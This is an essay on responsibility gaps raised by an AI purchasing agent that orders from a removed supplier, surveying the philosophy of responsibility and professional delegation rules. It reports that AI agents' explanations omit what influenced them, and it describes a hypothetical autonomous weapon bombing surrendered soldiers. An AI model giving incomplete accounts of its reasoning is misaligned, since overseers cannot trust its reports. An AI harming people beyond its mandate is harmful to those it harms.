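She should not treat the answer as evidence that the supplier was approved or that the agent checked. She also should not assume that something had no influence because the agent didn't mention it, since the experiments found many omissions. An admission that the agent took the first name would deserve more weight than a respectable reason, but it would also need testing.

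If the head of purchasing asks why Dana trusted the agent to work overnight, the agent's explanation of this order won't help her much, because she made that decision before the order existed. She could answer far better with test results from before she made it, such as how often the agent ordered from removed suppliers when Marco's team gave it a list that included them. Whether the agent itself could ever owe an answer is a separate dispute.

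Sometimes a rerun will be impossible, perhaps because the provider has retired the model. Dana could then truthfully say that she knows what the agent read and did but not why it preferred supplier 417. The head of purchasing could reasonably ask why the company gave purchasing authority to a system whose choices it could not later test.

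## Can anyone justify an action that no person chose?

Suppose the investigation goes as well as it can. The records show that the sub-agent used an old list, and the reruns show that the purchasing agent tends to take the first supplier it sees marked as approved. The head of purchasing has a good explanation of the order, but nobody has justified it, and it is unclear who could try. Neither Dana nor Marco chose supplier 417, and neither did the head of purchasing or anyone at the vendor. Philosophers have debated cases like this since 2004, mostly using lifts, robots and weapons as examples.

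### Losing control of a machine that learns

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people normally divide responsibility for machines. A manual describes how a device will behave, and anyone who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the device behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Responsibility depends on control, which for Matthias means knowing the particular facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.

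This arrangement fails for machines that keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering could not remove all such errors, since the system learns by trial and error. Matthias also argues that statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about the lift that failed.

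In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers whether responsibility could pass to the machine, using the example of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a known risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may miss. But a shell doesn't choose its target, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to hold the officer responsible. Sparrow holds that the weapon itself could be morally responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment requires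 something that can suffer.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an action only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it.
2. Nobody who makes or uses a sufficiently autonomous machine has that knowledge of, and control over, its particular actions.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for those actions.
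5. For some of them, somebody ought to be.
6. So there is a responsibility gap.

Sparrow defends premise 5 by arguing that respect for an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who that person is and what reasons they had.

Having a person click "approve" would not necessarily close the gap. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who fires at an icon that an AI system has labelled as hostile, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the label is wrong. Dana would have been in a similar position if she had woken at 02:14 and approved an order marked "approved supplier".

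Premise 2 needs some care in her case. Matthias's machines rewrite their own settings as they work, which a commercial language model usually doesn't do. The purchasing agent's behaviour still depends on whatever text it reads that night, so neither its provider nor Marco could have predicted this particular order, though they could have predicted this kind of order, since lists often go out of date. Matthias similarly allows in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, though not for what a particular lift did that afternoon.

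### The same argument about reasons

The argument so far concerns control. A version of it about answerability depends on the difference between explaining something and justifying it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, points out that "Why are you so short?" can only be a request for an explanation, because nobody can justify their height. A person is answerable for something only if it makes sense to ask them to justify it. Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the same distinction to separate an answerable person from an eyewitness, who gives a detached report of what happened.

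Dana looks more like the eyewitness. She can describe what the agent read and did, but she was asleep, and she had no view about supplier 417. The argument can be restated for her case:

- **A1.** To answer for an action is to give the reasons behind it and defend them.
- **A2.** Only someone who acted on those reasons can do this. Anyone else can only report them.
- **A3.** No person acted on the reasons behind the order from supplier 417.
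- **A4.** The purchasing agent cannot be held to account.
- **A5.** So nobody can answer for the order.

Better prediction would weaken the argument about control but might not weaken this one. Suppose the provider had proved that the agent always takes the first approved name. Everyone could then have foreseen the order from supplier 417, but "it was first on the list" would still not be any person's reason for preferring that supplier. It would be someone's reason only if somebody had decided beforehand that the first approved name was good enough.

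### One kind of responsibility or three

If A5 is true, how much is lost depends on whether answerability is the only form of responsibility or one of several. David Shoemaker argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that there are three forms. Talbert (2016) explains how they differ in a review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Attributability concerns a person's character, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain. Answerability concerns their judgement, and the fitting responses are ones such as pride and regret. Accountability concerns their regard for other people, and the fitting responses are anger and gratitude. Shoemaker's "accountability" is therefore narrower than the relation between an actor and a forum that Bovens described.

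Shoemaker holds that an answerable person must be able to say why they did something instead of not doing it, which requires seeing the reasons on both sides. A psychopath who can't see other people's interests as reasons may deserve disdain for cruelty without being answerable for it. It may be fitting to be angry at some adults with mild intellectual disabilities for hurting someone, even if it would be less fitting to criticise their judgement.

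Smith replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On this view, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements about reasons, including many attitudes and unintended omissions. Shoemaker contrasts a husband who buys his wife her least favourite flowers every year with one who has several affairs. The first wife is quietly disappointed, but the second is angry enough to swing a golf club. Shoemaker sees two kinds of responsibility here, while Smith sees the same kind in both cases and a difference in seriousness. The first wife could eventually lose her temper over the flowers without any change in her husband or his conduct.

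Smith's view grew out of T. M. Scanlon's work, although Smith notes that Scanlon has since moved away from the idea that moral criticism implicitly demands justification. The labels can also be confusing, because Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, describes Scanlon and Smith as holding that attributability is all there is to responsibility, while Smith prefers to describe the view in terms of answerability.

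If Smith is right, Dana is not responsible for the choice of supplier 417 in any sense, because it reflects no judgement of hers. But she may well be responsible for never asking where the vendor got its list, since that omission reflects what she thought worth checking. On Shoemaker's view, if Dana knew that colleagues in the warehouse would have to deal with any bad deliveries and didn't care, they could fittingly be angry with her even if she could not answer for the choice itself.

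### Four gaps, and a standard for human control

"Gap" can also refer to at least four problems. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for a harm. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain or defend to one another the results of using a machine. A public accountability gap is a similar failure towards citizens, for instance when an official can't account for a benefits decision that software made. In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and run a system don't know what they should do to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to do it.

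The pump maker could tolerate a culpability gap, since a company can absorb the loss from a bad order without finding anyone to blame. The active responsibility gap is more worrying, and it probably describes the case best, since it was apparently nobody's job to keep the vendor's list current.

One approach aims to design systems that prevent such gaps. Under the standard of "meaningful human control", people can control a machine without choosing or predicting each thing it does, so premise 2 is false of a well-designed system. The standard has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system, including the people and procedures around the machine, to respond to the relevant reasons of the humans who design and use it. Tracing requires that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility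 for its effects.

Reruns could provide evidence about tracking. If the agent nearly always avoided supplier 417 after seeing that the company had removed it, the agent was responding to Dana's reason for the rule. The arrangement around the agent did not respond to that reason, because Tuesday's removal never reached the list the sub-agent used. Tracing also looks doubtful. Dana understood purchasing, Marco understood the software, and the vendor knew where its list came from, but perhaps nobody knew enough about all three.

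This reply to the gap argument shows only how a company could have kept control. If the company didn't, A5 may still be true of the order. It is also hard to say whose reasons a system should track when people's reasons conflict. The head of purchasing might want the lowest price while Dana wants a supplier who delivers on time.

### Denying that anything is missing

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that everyday ideas about responsibility can handle the supposed gaps. On their definition, a gap exists only if it seems fitting to hold people to account to some degree and nobody is accountable to that degree. They doubt that new technology produces such cases. People who knowingly set something risky in motion can be accountable for the risk, much as the owner of an unpredictable dog is. If they took every reasonable care, the harm may be an accident, for which it isn't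 fitting to hold anyone to account. If Köhler, Roughley and Sauer are right, premises 4 and 5 are never true of the same action.

Matthias agrees that if a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, the loss is an accident. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. But Sparrow gives a good reason not to treat every case this way. Accidents happen in all wars, yet it is unethical to adopt a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. A milder form of this objection would apply to a company that moved all its purchasing to agents and called each bad order an accident.

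John Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that gaps exist and argues that people should sometimes welcome them, which in effect limits premise 5. The idea is most plausible when every option seriously wrongs someone, such as when deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. Letting a machine decide might spare a doctor a terrible burden. The idea is less plausible for the patient's family, who may still want to know why, and it doesn't apply to the pump parts case.

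Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of entity, so on this view premise 1 wrongly describes it as a fixed status with strict entry conditions. People can object to what a machine did, correct or restrict it, and demand answers from the humans around it. This also gives some reason to doubt premise 3.

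Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) distinguishes two views of responsibility. Some philosophers think that capacities such as control and knowledge make a person responsible, and that others may hold the person responsible only because they are. Others, following P. F. Strawson, think the practice of holding people responsible comes first and determines who is responsible. In their selective survey of the debate, Oimann and Tollon found nobody who put the practice first and also believed in a responsibility gap. Anyone who finds the gap argument compelling has therefore probably already accepted the first view in this much older dispute.

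Some views explain responsibility by the practice of holding people responsible. A well-known objection is that toddlers wouldn't become morally responsible if most people began to treat them that way. Defenders usually reply that holding someone responsible must also be fitting, and the dispute then moves to what makes it fitting. Answerability raises a further problem, because a flexible practice can make Dana the person to ask about the order without giving her the reasons for it.

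### Answering for what someone else did

When parents apologise for a window their child broke, they take responsibility for what someone else did. Trystan Goetze argues that the makers of autonomous systems should take this kind of vicarious responsibility for their systems. Contrary to premise 1, they don't need to have controlled the particular outcome. It is enough that they are morally entangled with the system, meaning that what it does is closely tied to their own role and identity. A parent who said "that was the child, not me" would have misunderstood what being a parent involves, and Goetze thinks computing professionals who disown their systems make a similar mistake.

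Goetze writes mainly about the people who build systems, but the idea extends naturally to someone who sets an agent to work in her own name. Dana could say, "My agent did this, and I'm sorry," and it would be odd for her to add that it had nothing to do with her.

The comparison also shows that vicarious responsibility doesn't supply a justification. A parent can apologise and pay for the window without being able to justify the child's throw. Goetze gives a good reason to reject the idea that only the one who acted can owe a response, but the response owed is apology and repair, which isn't an answer for the order on A1's definition. The extent of the entanglement is also hard to settle. Sparrow makes the opposite point about parents, that their responsibility ends once their children have left their care. A commercial agent may leave its makers' care on the day a customer installs it.

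Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a more formal arrangement in which a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would meet Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible, and it has the advantage that the person knows beforehand what they have agreed to. At the pump maker, the head of purchasing might accept responsibility for all the agent's orders.

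Such a promise can settle who takes the consequences, but it can't supply reasons the signatory never had. It also works badly if the person with high standing passes the responsibility to someone junior, who then becomes a "moral crumple zone" and absorbs the blame for a system they hardly control.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener argues that the problem is the reverse of a gap, because too many people are answerable. On this view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if two things are true:

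- they caused it or contributed to it
- they had an obligation to guard against that type of harm

Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, "strict" because the person need not have been at fault. On this view, Premise 1 is false of answerability, because a person can be answerable for a particular outcome without having foreseen or controlled it.

In the main example, from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver caused the death and, like all drivers, had an obligation to guard against accidents. The parents may therefore ask him to account for his part in it, and he must reply. He might say only that he took every care and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener thinks he owes the parents a reply even if they already know that he wasn't at fault.

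To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. When someone fails to do what they had reason to do, the reason doesn't disappear but becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's obligation to protect pedestrians survives the accident, and answering the family is part of the next best thing he can do. If he shrugged the accident off as bad luck, he would disrespect them and harm them further.

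With an AI system, many people can meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when others are responsible too.

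Kiener excludes people whose contribution never took effect. If a fault in Carol's backup system would have caused the crash, but Dan's settings caused it first, only Dan is answerable for it.

Philosophers disagree about how to measure people's contributions to an outcome, so it can be hard to start with whoever contributed most. Suppose two assassins shoot the same victim. In one version either bullet alone would have killed, and in another both were necessary. Each assassin did more in the first version if causing something means supplying the energy that brings it about, but more in the second if it means making a difference to whether it happens. Kiener concludes that a smaller contribution may weaken a person's obligation to answer, or make it reasonable to ask others first, but doesn't remove the obligation.

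The bad order is a case of joint causation. It would not have happened if the vendor had updated its list, if Marco's team had made the order system reject removed suppliers, or if Dana had told the agent to check the register. The head of purchasing contributed by allowing orders of that size overnight. All of them arguably had some obligation to guard against purchases from unapproved suppliers. Kiener would probably add the engineers who built the agent, since everyone who develops or uses an AI system is supposed to share a general obligation to guard against its usual risks. That seems too broad, because an engineer who improved the model's arithmetic had little to do with keeping supplier lists current.

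When many people are answerable for an action, nobody can question them all, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that one of them could step forward and take responsibility. That person was already answerable, so this would avoid the common objection that such declarations create responsibility from nothing. It would give others permission to direct their questions to that person without treating them unfairly.

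Shoemaker rejects the conclusion about the lorry driver. The driver doesn't endorse any reason for hitting pedestrians and has no grounds to make his decisions differently next time, so he has no judgement to answer for. Kiener acknowledges that the argument for strict answerability is an inference to the best account of what the driver owes, and is not conclusive. The argument is persuasive to a point, since hardly anyone would admire a driver who refused to speak to the parents.

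But the driver's answer is about his own driving, and in his case there is nothing else to ask about, because nobody selected the child. In Dana's case, something did select supplier 417. Dana, Marco and the vendor could each fully explain the care they took, and the head of purchasing would still not have heard anyone defend the selection. So many people may have to answer for their contributions even though nobody can answer for the act.

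Strict answerability also applies only to harms. If the parts had been cheap and excellent, an auditor might still ask why the company bought from a removed supplier, and Kiener's two conditions would not determine who had to reply. They are sufficient conditions, so this doesn't refute the view, but many of the questions people ask inside companies are about actions that harmed nobody.

### Could the agent itself answer?

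A4, the premise that the agent cannot be held to account, has received less scrutiny than the premises about people. Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant approach it by looking at human responsibility. They cite evidence from cognitive science suggesting that people often don't know why they acted and have less control over their behaviour than they think. If responsibility required full knowledge and control, people would often not be responsible either. They therefore favour theories on which we hold people responsible largely to make them better at responding to reasons in future. Demanding an answer from a person can have that effect, even if their first answer is poor.

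Their wider project is about making systems answerable, where a "system" includes the people and organisations around the software. A purchasing service could let buyers challenge an order, receive reasons for it, and get the process changed if the reasons are bad. This would provide much of what people want from answerability without anyone having to decide whether the software has a mind.

Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that the main difficulty is a lack of mutual vulnerability. People who answer to one another can hurt, shame or exclude each other. Software has no such stake in the exchange, and a large company behind it may have very little.

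A4's denial raises several smaller questions, including whether the agent responds to reasons at all and whether it can report them truthfully. An agent that avoids a removed supplier when it can see the removal meets a modest version of what Shoemaker's question demands. Its ability to report its reasons truthfully is more doubtful, since models often leave out what influenced them.

The hardest question is whether an AI agent can owe anyone a reply. An obligation seems to need someone who could recognise it and whom others could rightly reproach for ignoring it. Sparrow argues that a machine would have to be able to suffer in a way that moved people as human suffering does, so that anyone who punished it for something it hadn't done would owe it recompense. A purchasing agent that met this standard would presumably also have a claim to limits on its work. Sparrow doubts that machines will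 ever meet the standard, and adds that robot soldiers who met it would defeat the purpose of using robots, because people would have to mourn them.

Sparrow's standard may be too demanding, since it relies on punishment, and people routinely ask one another for reasons without thinking of punishing anyone. But even a weaker standard would require more than fluent replies. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) avoids the question of machine minds by proposing five criteria for purely legal responsibility. Legal responsibility of this kind, like the algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose, would leave the agent unable to justify what it did. A4 seems right for current agents.

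### Answering for the delegation and answering for the order

The head of purchasing can ask Dana, "Why did you let an agent place orders overnight?" and "Why did we buy from supplier 417?" Only the first question is about something Dana chose. She delegated for reasons such as saving time, and she can defend that choice against the alternative of approving each order in the morning. A1 to A3 don't affect this answer. The head of purchasing can defend the 20,000-euro limit in the same way.

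Her answer may be a bad one. Babushkina argues in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* that people who rely on AI when making decisions are obliged to evaluate the reasons it gives them. In one example, someone decides whether to take an animal home based on a system's estimate that it is probably a dog. The system has a high reported success rate, but it learned from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, so it is really detecting snow. The word "approved" in the sub-agent's reply was just as unreliable. Dana could not have checked it at 02:14, but she could have asked on Monday what an approval would be based on. Licensed professions have rules about how much a delegator must check.

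A person can sometimes justify an action that no person chose. A1 conflates the reasons that led to an action with the reasons that make it right. These are often different, and someone who didn't act can still give the reasons that make the action right. A new manager can defend a contract that a predecessor signed, and may do it better than the predecessor would have. Similarly, if the agent had picked an approved supplier with good parts at a fair price, Dana could have justified the order by pointing to those facts, even if the agent had only taken the first name on the list.

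No one can justify the actual order, which was outside the mandate, because it was wrong. The same would be true if a human buyer had placed it. As Smith's view implies, people can be answerable for things they cannot justify, so a failed justification isn't a responsibility gap.

The smaller, more specific loss is that no one's judgement about supplier 417 is open to criticism. A human buyer could have said, "I assumed the list was current, because it always had been." That would not have excused the order, but the head of purchasing could have questioned the assumption, and the buyer would have owed a reply. When the agent placed the order, nobody made that assumption. The head of purchasing can learn from reruns that the agent behaves as if lists are current, and can ask Dana and Marco why they left it that way.

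This hardly matters for pump parts. The company mainly needs to know whether the purchase was acceptable and how to prevent another bad one, and it can learn both from answers about the delegation. It matters more when the person asking is entitled to the reasons that actually decided their case. Suppose a similar agent rejects a job applicant and a manager later finds respectable grounds for the rejection. The manager may have shown that the company was permitted to reject the applicant. But if the agent had stopped reading after the first ten applications, those grounds played no part in the decision, and the manager would be giving a false reason by citing them.

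## What do licensed professions require of someone who delegates?

Dana's employer decides what she must do when she hands over an order, because buying pump parts doesn't require a licence. A nurse, lawyer, engineer or stockbroker who delegates work may also have to explain that decision to a regulator. These professions have detailed rules about which work a licensed person may delegate. They also have to settle whether that person answers only for the choice to delegate or for the result as well.

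Licensing restricts certain acts to named people who have shown they are competent. The Legal Services Act 2007, for example, reserves six activities in England and Wales, including conducting litigation and administering oaths. Anyone who carries on one of them without authorisation or an exemption commits a crime and can go to prison for up to two years. Giving legal advice is not a reserved activity, so it needs no licence.

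A licensing body is a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can question its members, judge their answers and stop them practising. It often has no such power over their assistants. The comments to *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* in the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct tell lawyers to bear in mind that nonlawyers "are not subject to professional discipline". If lawyers did not have to answer for work they delegated, the licensing body might have nobody it could question about that work.

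### The five rights in nursing

In the United States, state law determines what nurses may delegate. The *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), from the American Nurses Association and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, apply where state law doesn't address the question. Under the guidelines, a nurse delegates by letting a nursing assistant do a specific task outside their usual role, after extra training. Routine work covered by the assistant's basic training counts as assignment instead.

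A nurse who delegates must get five things right:

- the task, which must fit the assistant's job description or the workplace's written policies
- the circumstances, which means that the patient must be stable, and that the nurse must reconsider if the patient's condition changes
- the person, who must have the skills and knowledge for this task
- the directions and communication, which include specific instructions, a time for reporting back, and the assistant's agreement to do the task
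- the supervision and evaluation, which require the nurse to monitor the work, be ready to step in, and check afterwards how the patient is doing

Suppose a nurse asks a trained assistant to take a blood sample, but not from the patient's right arm. The nurse can delegate this because it follows a set procedure. The nurse could not ask the assistant to decide whether the patient needs the test, because ANA and NCSBN rule out delegating anything that requires clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decision-making. The assistant also may not change how the task is done without asking, so if the left arm looked unsuitable too, the assistant would have to stop and find the nurse.

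The nurse must know that the assistant has documented training and competence in this procedure. The employer has to provide the training and test people periodically, because someone who rarely performs a procedure can lose the skill. It also has to keep the test results on file.

The assistant also has a duty to turn down a task they don't feel competent to do, and may not pass a delegated task on to anyone else. Once they accept, they are "fully responsible for the delegated activity, skill or procedure", while the nurse remains accountable for the patient's care overall. If the assistant used the right arm anyway, they would have to answer for that. The nurse would presumably have to explain why she chose this assistant, how clearly she gave the instruction, and what she did when she found out.

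Whether the nurse also answers for the result is less clear. *Five Rights of Nursing Delegation*, an overview of the subject, describes the registered nurse as always accountable for the overall outcome of delegated tasks. The 2018 version of the UK Nursing and Midwifery Council's Code instead makes nurses accountable for their decisions to delegate. They must match the task to the other person's competence, supervise that person adequately, and confirm that the outcome meets the required standard. Because of that last duty, a British nurse can't defend a delegation solely by showing that it was sensible when she made it.

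### Reasonable efforts in American law firms

Almost every US jurisdiction has adopted some version of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. *Rule 5.1* covers lawyers who supervise other lawyers, and *Rule 5.3* (2022) covers lawyers who supervise everyone else, such as paralegals and investigators. The two rules have much the same structure.

Rule 5.3 requires a law firm's partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures in place to keep its assistants' conduct compatible with a lawyer's duties. A lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the assistant's conduct is compatible with those duties. A lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct only if the lawyer ordered it, approved it while knowing the specifics, or, as a partner or direct supervisor, learned of it in time to limit the damage and failed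 to take reasonable action.

Suppose a paralegal backdates a document. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer who told the paralegal to do it is responsible, and so is a supervising lawyer who notices before the document reaches the court and does nothing. A supervisor who finds out a year later, when nothing can be done, is not responsible for the backdating. The licensing body can still examine the supervisor's training and monitoring of the paralegal. If both were adequate, the supervisor has not broken any part of the rule.

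The American Bar Association's *ABA Model Guidelines for the Utilization of Paralegal Services* (2018) seem to go further. They make a lawyer "responsible for all of the professional actions of a paralegal" who works at the lawyer's direction. But they also defer to Rule 5.3. The most natural way to reconcile the two is to say that a lawyer always answers to the client for the quality of the work, whoever did it, but is guilty of someone else's misconduct only if the lawyer was involved in it or knowingly let it stand. The licensing body will mostly examine how the lawyer supervised the work.

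The guidelines say a lawyer may never delegate to a paralegal responsibility for taking on a client, setting the fee, or a legal opinion given to a client. Other limits vary by state. The Florida Bar has allowed paralegals to handle property closings with no lawyer present, as long as they give no legal advice and make no impromptu decisions that a lawyer should make. Georgia's Supreme Court considers the closing itself the practice of law.

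Before delegating to a paralegal, a lawyer should check that the paralegal has enough education and experience for the task. The lawyer should then give adequate instructions, monitor progress and review the finished work. The same duties also apply to outside help. For example, a Minnesota lawyer who hires a document-management company must consider its experience and reputation, the kind of work involved, and its terms for protecting client information.

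In *Spencer v. Steinman*, a 1998 federal case in Pennsylvania, a lawyer asked a paralegal to handle a subpoena for documents, and she failed to serve it on the parties to the lawsuit. According to the American Bar Association's guidelines, the court sanctioned the lawyer because he had neither made sure she was adequately trained nor adequately supervised her. A court rather than a licensing body imposed the penalty, but the reasoning closely matches Rule 5.3.

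A single lapse with one paralegal can also point to a problem with the whole office. The notes to Rule 5.3 of the Ohio Rules of Professional Conduct list two disciplinary cases in which the Ohio Supreme Court relied on the model rule. The court read that rule as creating a duty to maintain office procedures that ensure that delegated legal work is completed properly.

### Mazur and the meaning of "carry on"

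English lawyers recently spent six months unsure whether a common form of delegation was a crime. The dispute behind the Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives* (2026) began when Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart refused to pay more than £50,000 in fees to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The firm hired Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors to recover the money. Peter Middleton, head of commercial litigation at Goldsmith Bowers, drafted the claim form and filed it online. He worked under a solicitor's supervision but had no practising certificate, so Mazur and Stuart argued that he was unlawfully conducting litigation.

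On 16 September 2025, the High Court held that an unauthorised employee may support a solicitor in conducting litigation but may not conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. Law firms routinely delegated in this way, and Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm that followed the ruling.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 31 March 2026. It reasoned that, in the phrase "carry on the conduct of litigation", the "conduct of litigation" refers to tasks such as starting a claim, and to "carry on" those tasks means to direct, control and be responsible for them. An employee can therefore perform all of these tasks without carrying on the litigation, provided a solicitor keeps the responsibility. The judges also noted that solicitors had delegated in this way since Victorian times, and they found no sign that Parliament had meant to stop them in 2007.

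In English litigation, a solicitor can delegate any task but remains formally responsible for each step. The solicitor also keeps the professional duties that go with that responsibility, including maintaining proper standards of work, acting in the client's best interests and acting independently before the court.

The judges also had to decide how closely a solicitor must supervise an employee. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor must approve the documents for every claim before an employee files it, even if the legal deadline was about to pass and nobody could reach the solicitor. It later accepted an exception for routine work, such as simple debt claims, under rigorous controls. The court held that the Act doesn't require this degree of prior approval. Some work will need approval in advance, but for routine matters it may be enough for the solicitor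 to meet the employee regularly and check a sample of their work.

An employee does not automatically commit an offence when a solicitor supervises them poorly. The Court of Appeal's press summary, *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), described delegation as lawful "provided" that the solicitor had made appropriate arrangements for supervision. The revised judgment instead treats those arrangements "as a matter of regulation", so a careless solicitor answers to the regulator. But the employee must really be acting for the solicitor, and would commit an offence by running a case alone while the solicitor merely lent their name to it.

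The solicitor must also have a right that can be delegated. In *Baxter v Doble* (2023), a landlord without a solicitor hired a legal executive to help with a claim for possession of a property. The landlord was entitled to conduct the case personally but could not transfer that right. The High Court found that the legal executive had taken responsibility for steps such as filing the claim and had therefore broken the law. She escaped punishment because she did not know, and could not reasonably have been expected to know, that she was committing an offence.

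In November 2024, Ashall reported himself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) over the Mazur dispute, concerned that Middleton might have started proceedings without being entitled to. Two weeks later, the SRA decided not to investigate, reasoning that employees of an authorised firm could carry out reserved activities. The Court of Appeal later called that reasoning wrong in law. The decision was still easy to defend, because Ashall and Middleton spoke regularly about individual cases and met every month to discuss Middleton's work, and the court had no doubt that Ashall was responsible for the claim.

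### What the SRA expects of a supervisor

The SRA had supported the stricter view of delegation in court. After losing, it revised its guidance, which grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. In the new version, *Effective supervision*, published in June 2026, the SRA reminds solicitors that they remain accountable for work done through the people they supervise.

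A supervisor must understand the work well enough to judge it, and must consider the employee's competence, how much judgement the work involves, and how much a mistake could harm the client. For low-risk, standardised work, checking a small sample may be enough, but the sample must include work that the employee didn't ask the supervisor to look at. Otherwise the supervisor would see only the problems the employee had already noticed. The SRA would not accept a solicitor with a full caseload looking at the work of ten paralegals only every few months.

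Solicitors should also record why they chose an arrangement, since they must be able to justify their decisions. The SRA may act over a serious failure of supervision even if no client suffered harm, but it accepts that negligent work does not always prove bad supervision.

The SRA illustrates how it enforces the rules with an invented case that closely resembles Dana's. Six paralegals at a conveyancing firm use a template to advise buyers about leases from one housing developer. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and clients receive wrong advice for more than five years. The supervising partner had never taught the paralegals how to use the template properly, and she checked their work only when they asked about something difficult. A disciplinary tribunal fines the firm £15,000. The partner's failure was that she had no way of finding out that the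 template was obsolete, rather than that she missed one error.

### Responsible charge and the engineer's seal

American engineering rules require a licensed engineer to be in "responsible charge" of engineering work, which takes more involvement than checking a sample. *Responsible Charge* (2017), a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers, quotes a model law that defines the term as direct control and personal supervision. The society expects the engineer to be actively engaged "from conception to completion".

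According to NSPE, other people may make engineering decisions only if the engineer has the authority to direct and control them. This is more permissive than nursing, where nurses cannot delegate judgement. It is also more demanding, because an engineer who was not involved in developing the drawings cannot take responsible charge by reviewing them at the end.

An engineer's seal is a stamp that identifies the engineer on plans and other formal documents. The North Carolina licensing board, NCBELS (2024), forbids engineers to seal a plan unless they were in responsible charge of the work. An engineer who seals a plan is therefore stating that they controlled the work, as well as that the plan is sound. An engineer who bought a stranger's design for a footbridge would be making a false statement by sealing it, even after checking every calculation and finding no mistakes.

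CSI (2024), an association for people who write construction specifications, explains that state laws usually require seals only on certain documents but require responsible charge for all licensed design work, sealed or not, at every stage of a project.

State rules differ in how an engineer can prove control. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists the kinds of acts that count as evidence, such as setting the method and quality controls, communicating with clients, reviewing designs and correcting errors. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1* requires engineers to keep whatever records they reasonably need to show that they supervised work regularly and effectively.

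The engineer doesn't always have to employ the people who do the work. North Carolina used to allow responsible charge only over employees, as NC Construction News' *Law* explains. The state now requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge and control of the work instead. The engineer also answers for the work itself, not just the decision to delegate it. The Alabama Administrative Code includes "legal responsibility for" the work in its definition of responsible charge, so an Alabama engineer can hardly disclaim responsibility for a colleague's miscalculation.

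### Supervision in US securities firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokerage firms, lets a firm delegate the work of supervising, but the firm keeps final responsibility for proper supervision. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed to achieve compliance" with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The system must include written procedures and, where applicable, a suitably registered supervisor, called a principal, for each type of business. People may not supervise their own activities, according to a summary of the rule by Comma Compliance, which sells compliance software.

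The president of a brokerage firm starts with ultimate responsibility but can delegate particular functions. FINRA explains that the president passes on responsibility for a function only if the delegation is reasonable and the president neither knows nor has reason to know that the other person is performing badly. An English solicitor can't pass on responsibility for a case in this way.

Suppose a brokerage firm's president appoints an experienced principal to supervise the bond traders, and one of them cheats a customer. The trader answers for the fraud, and the principal must explain why they missed it. The president may not be responsible for failing to supervise unless there were warning signs, such as several complaints about the bond desk. This test is stricter than the American Bar Association's Rule 5.3, under which a supervisor who did not order or approve an assistant's misconduct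 is responsible for it only if they actually knew about it in time to act.

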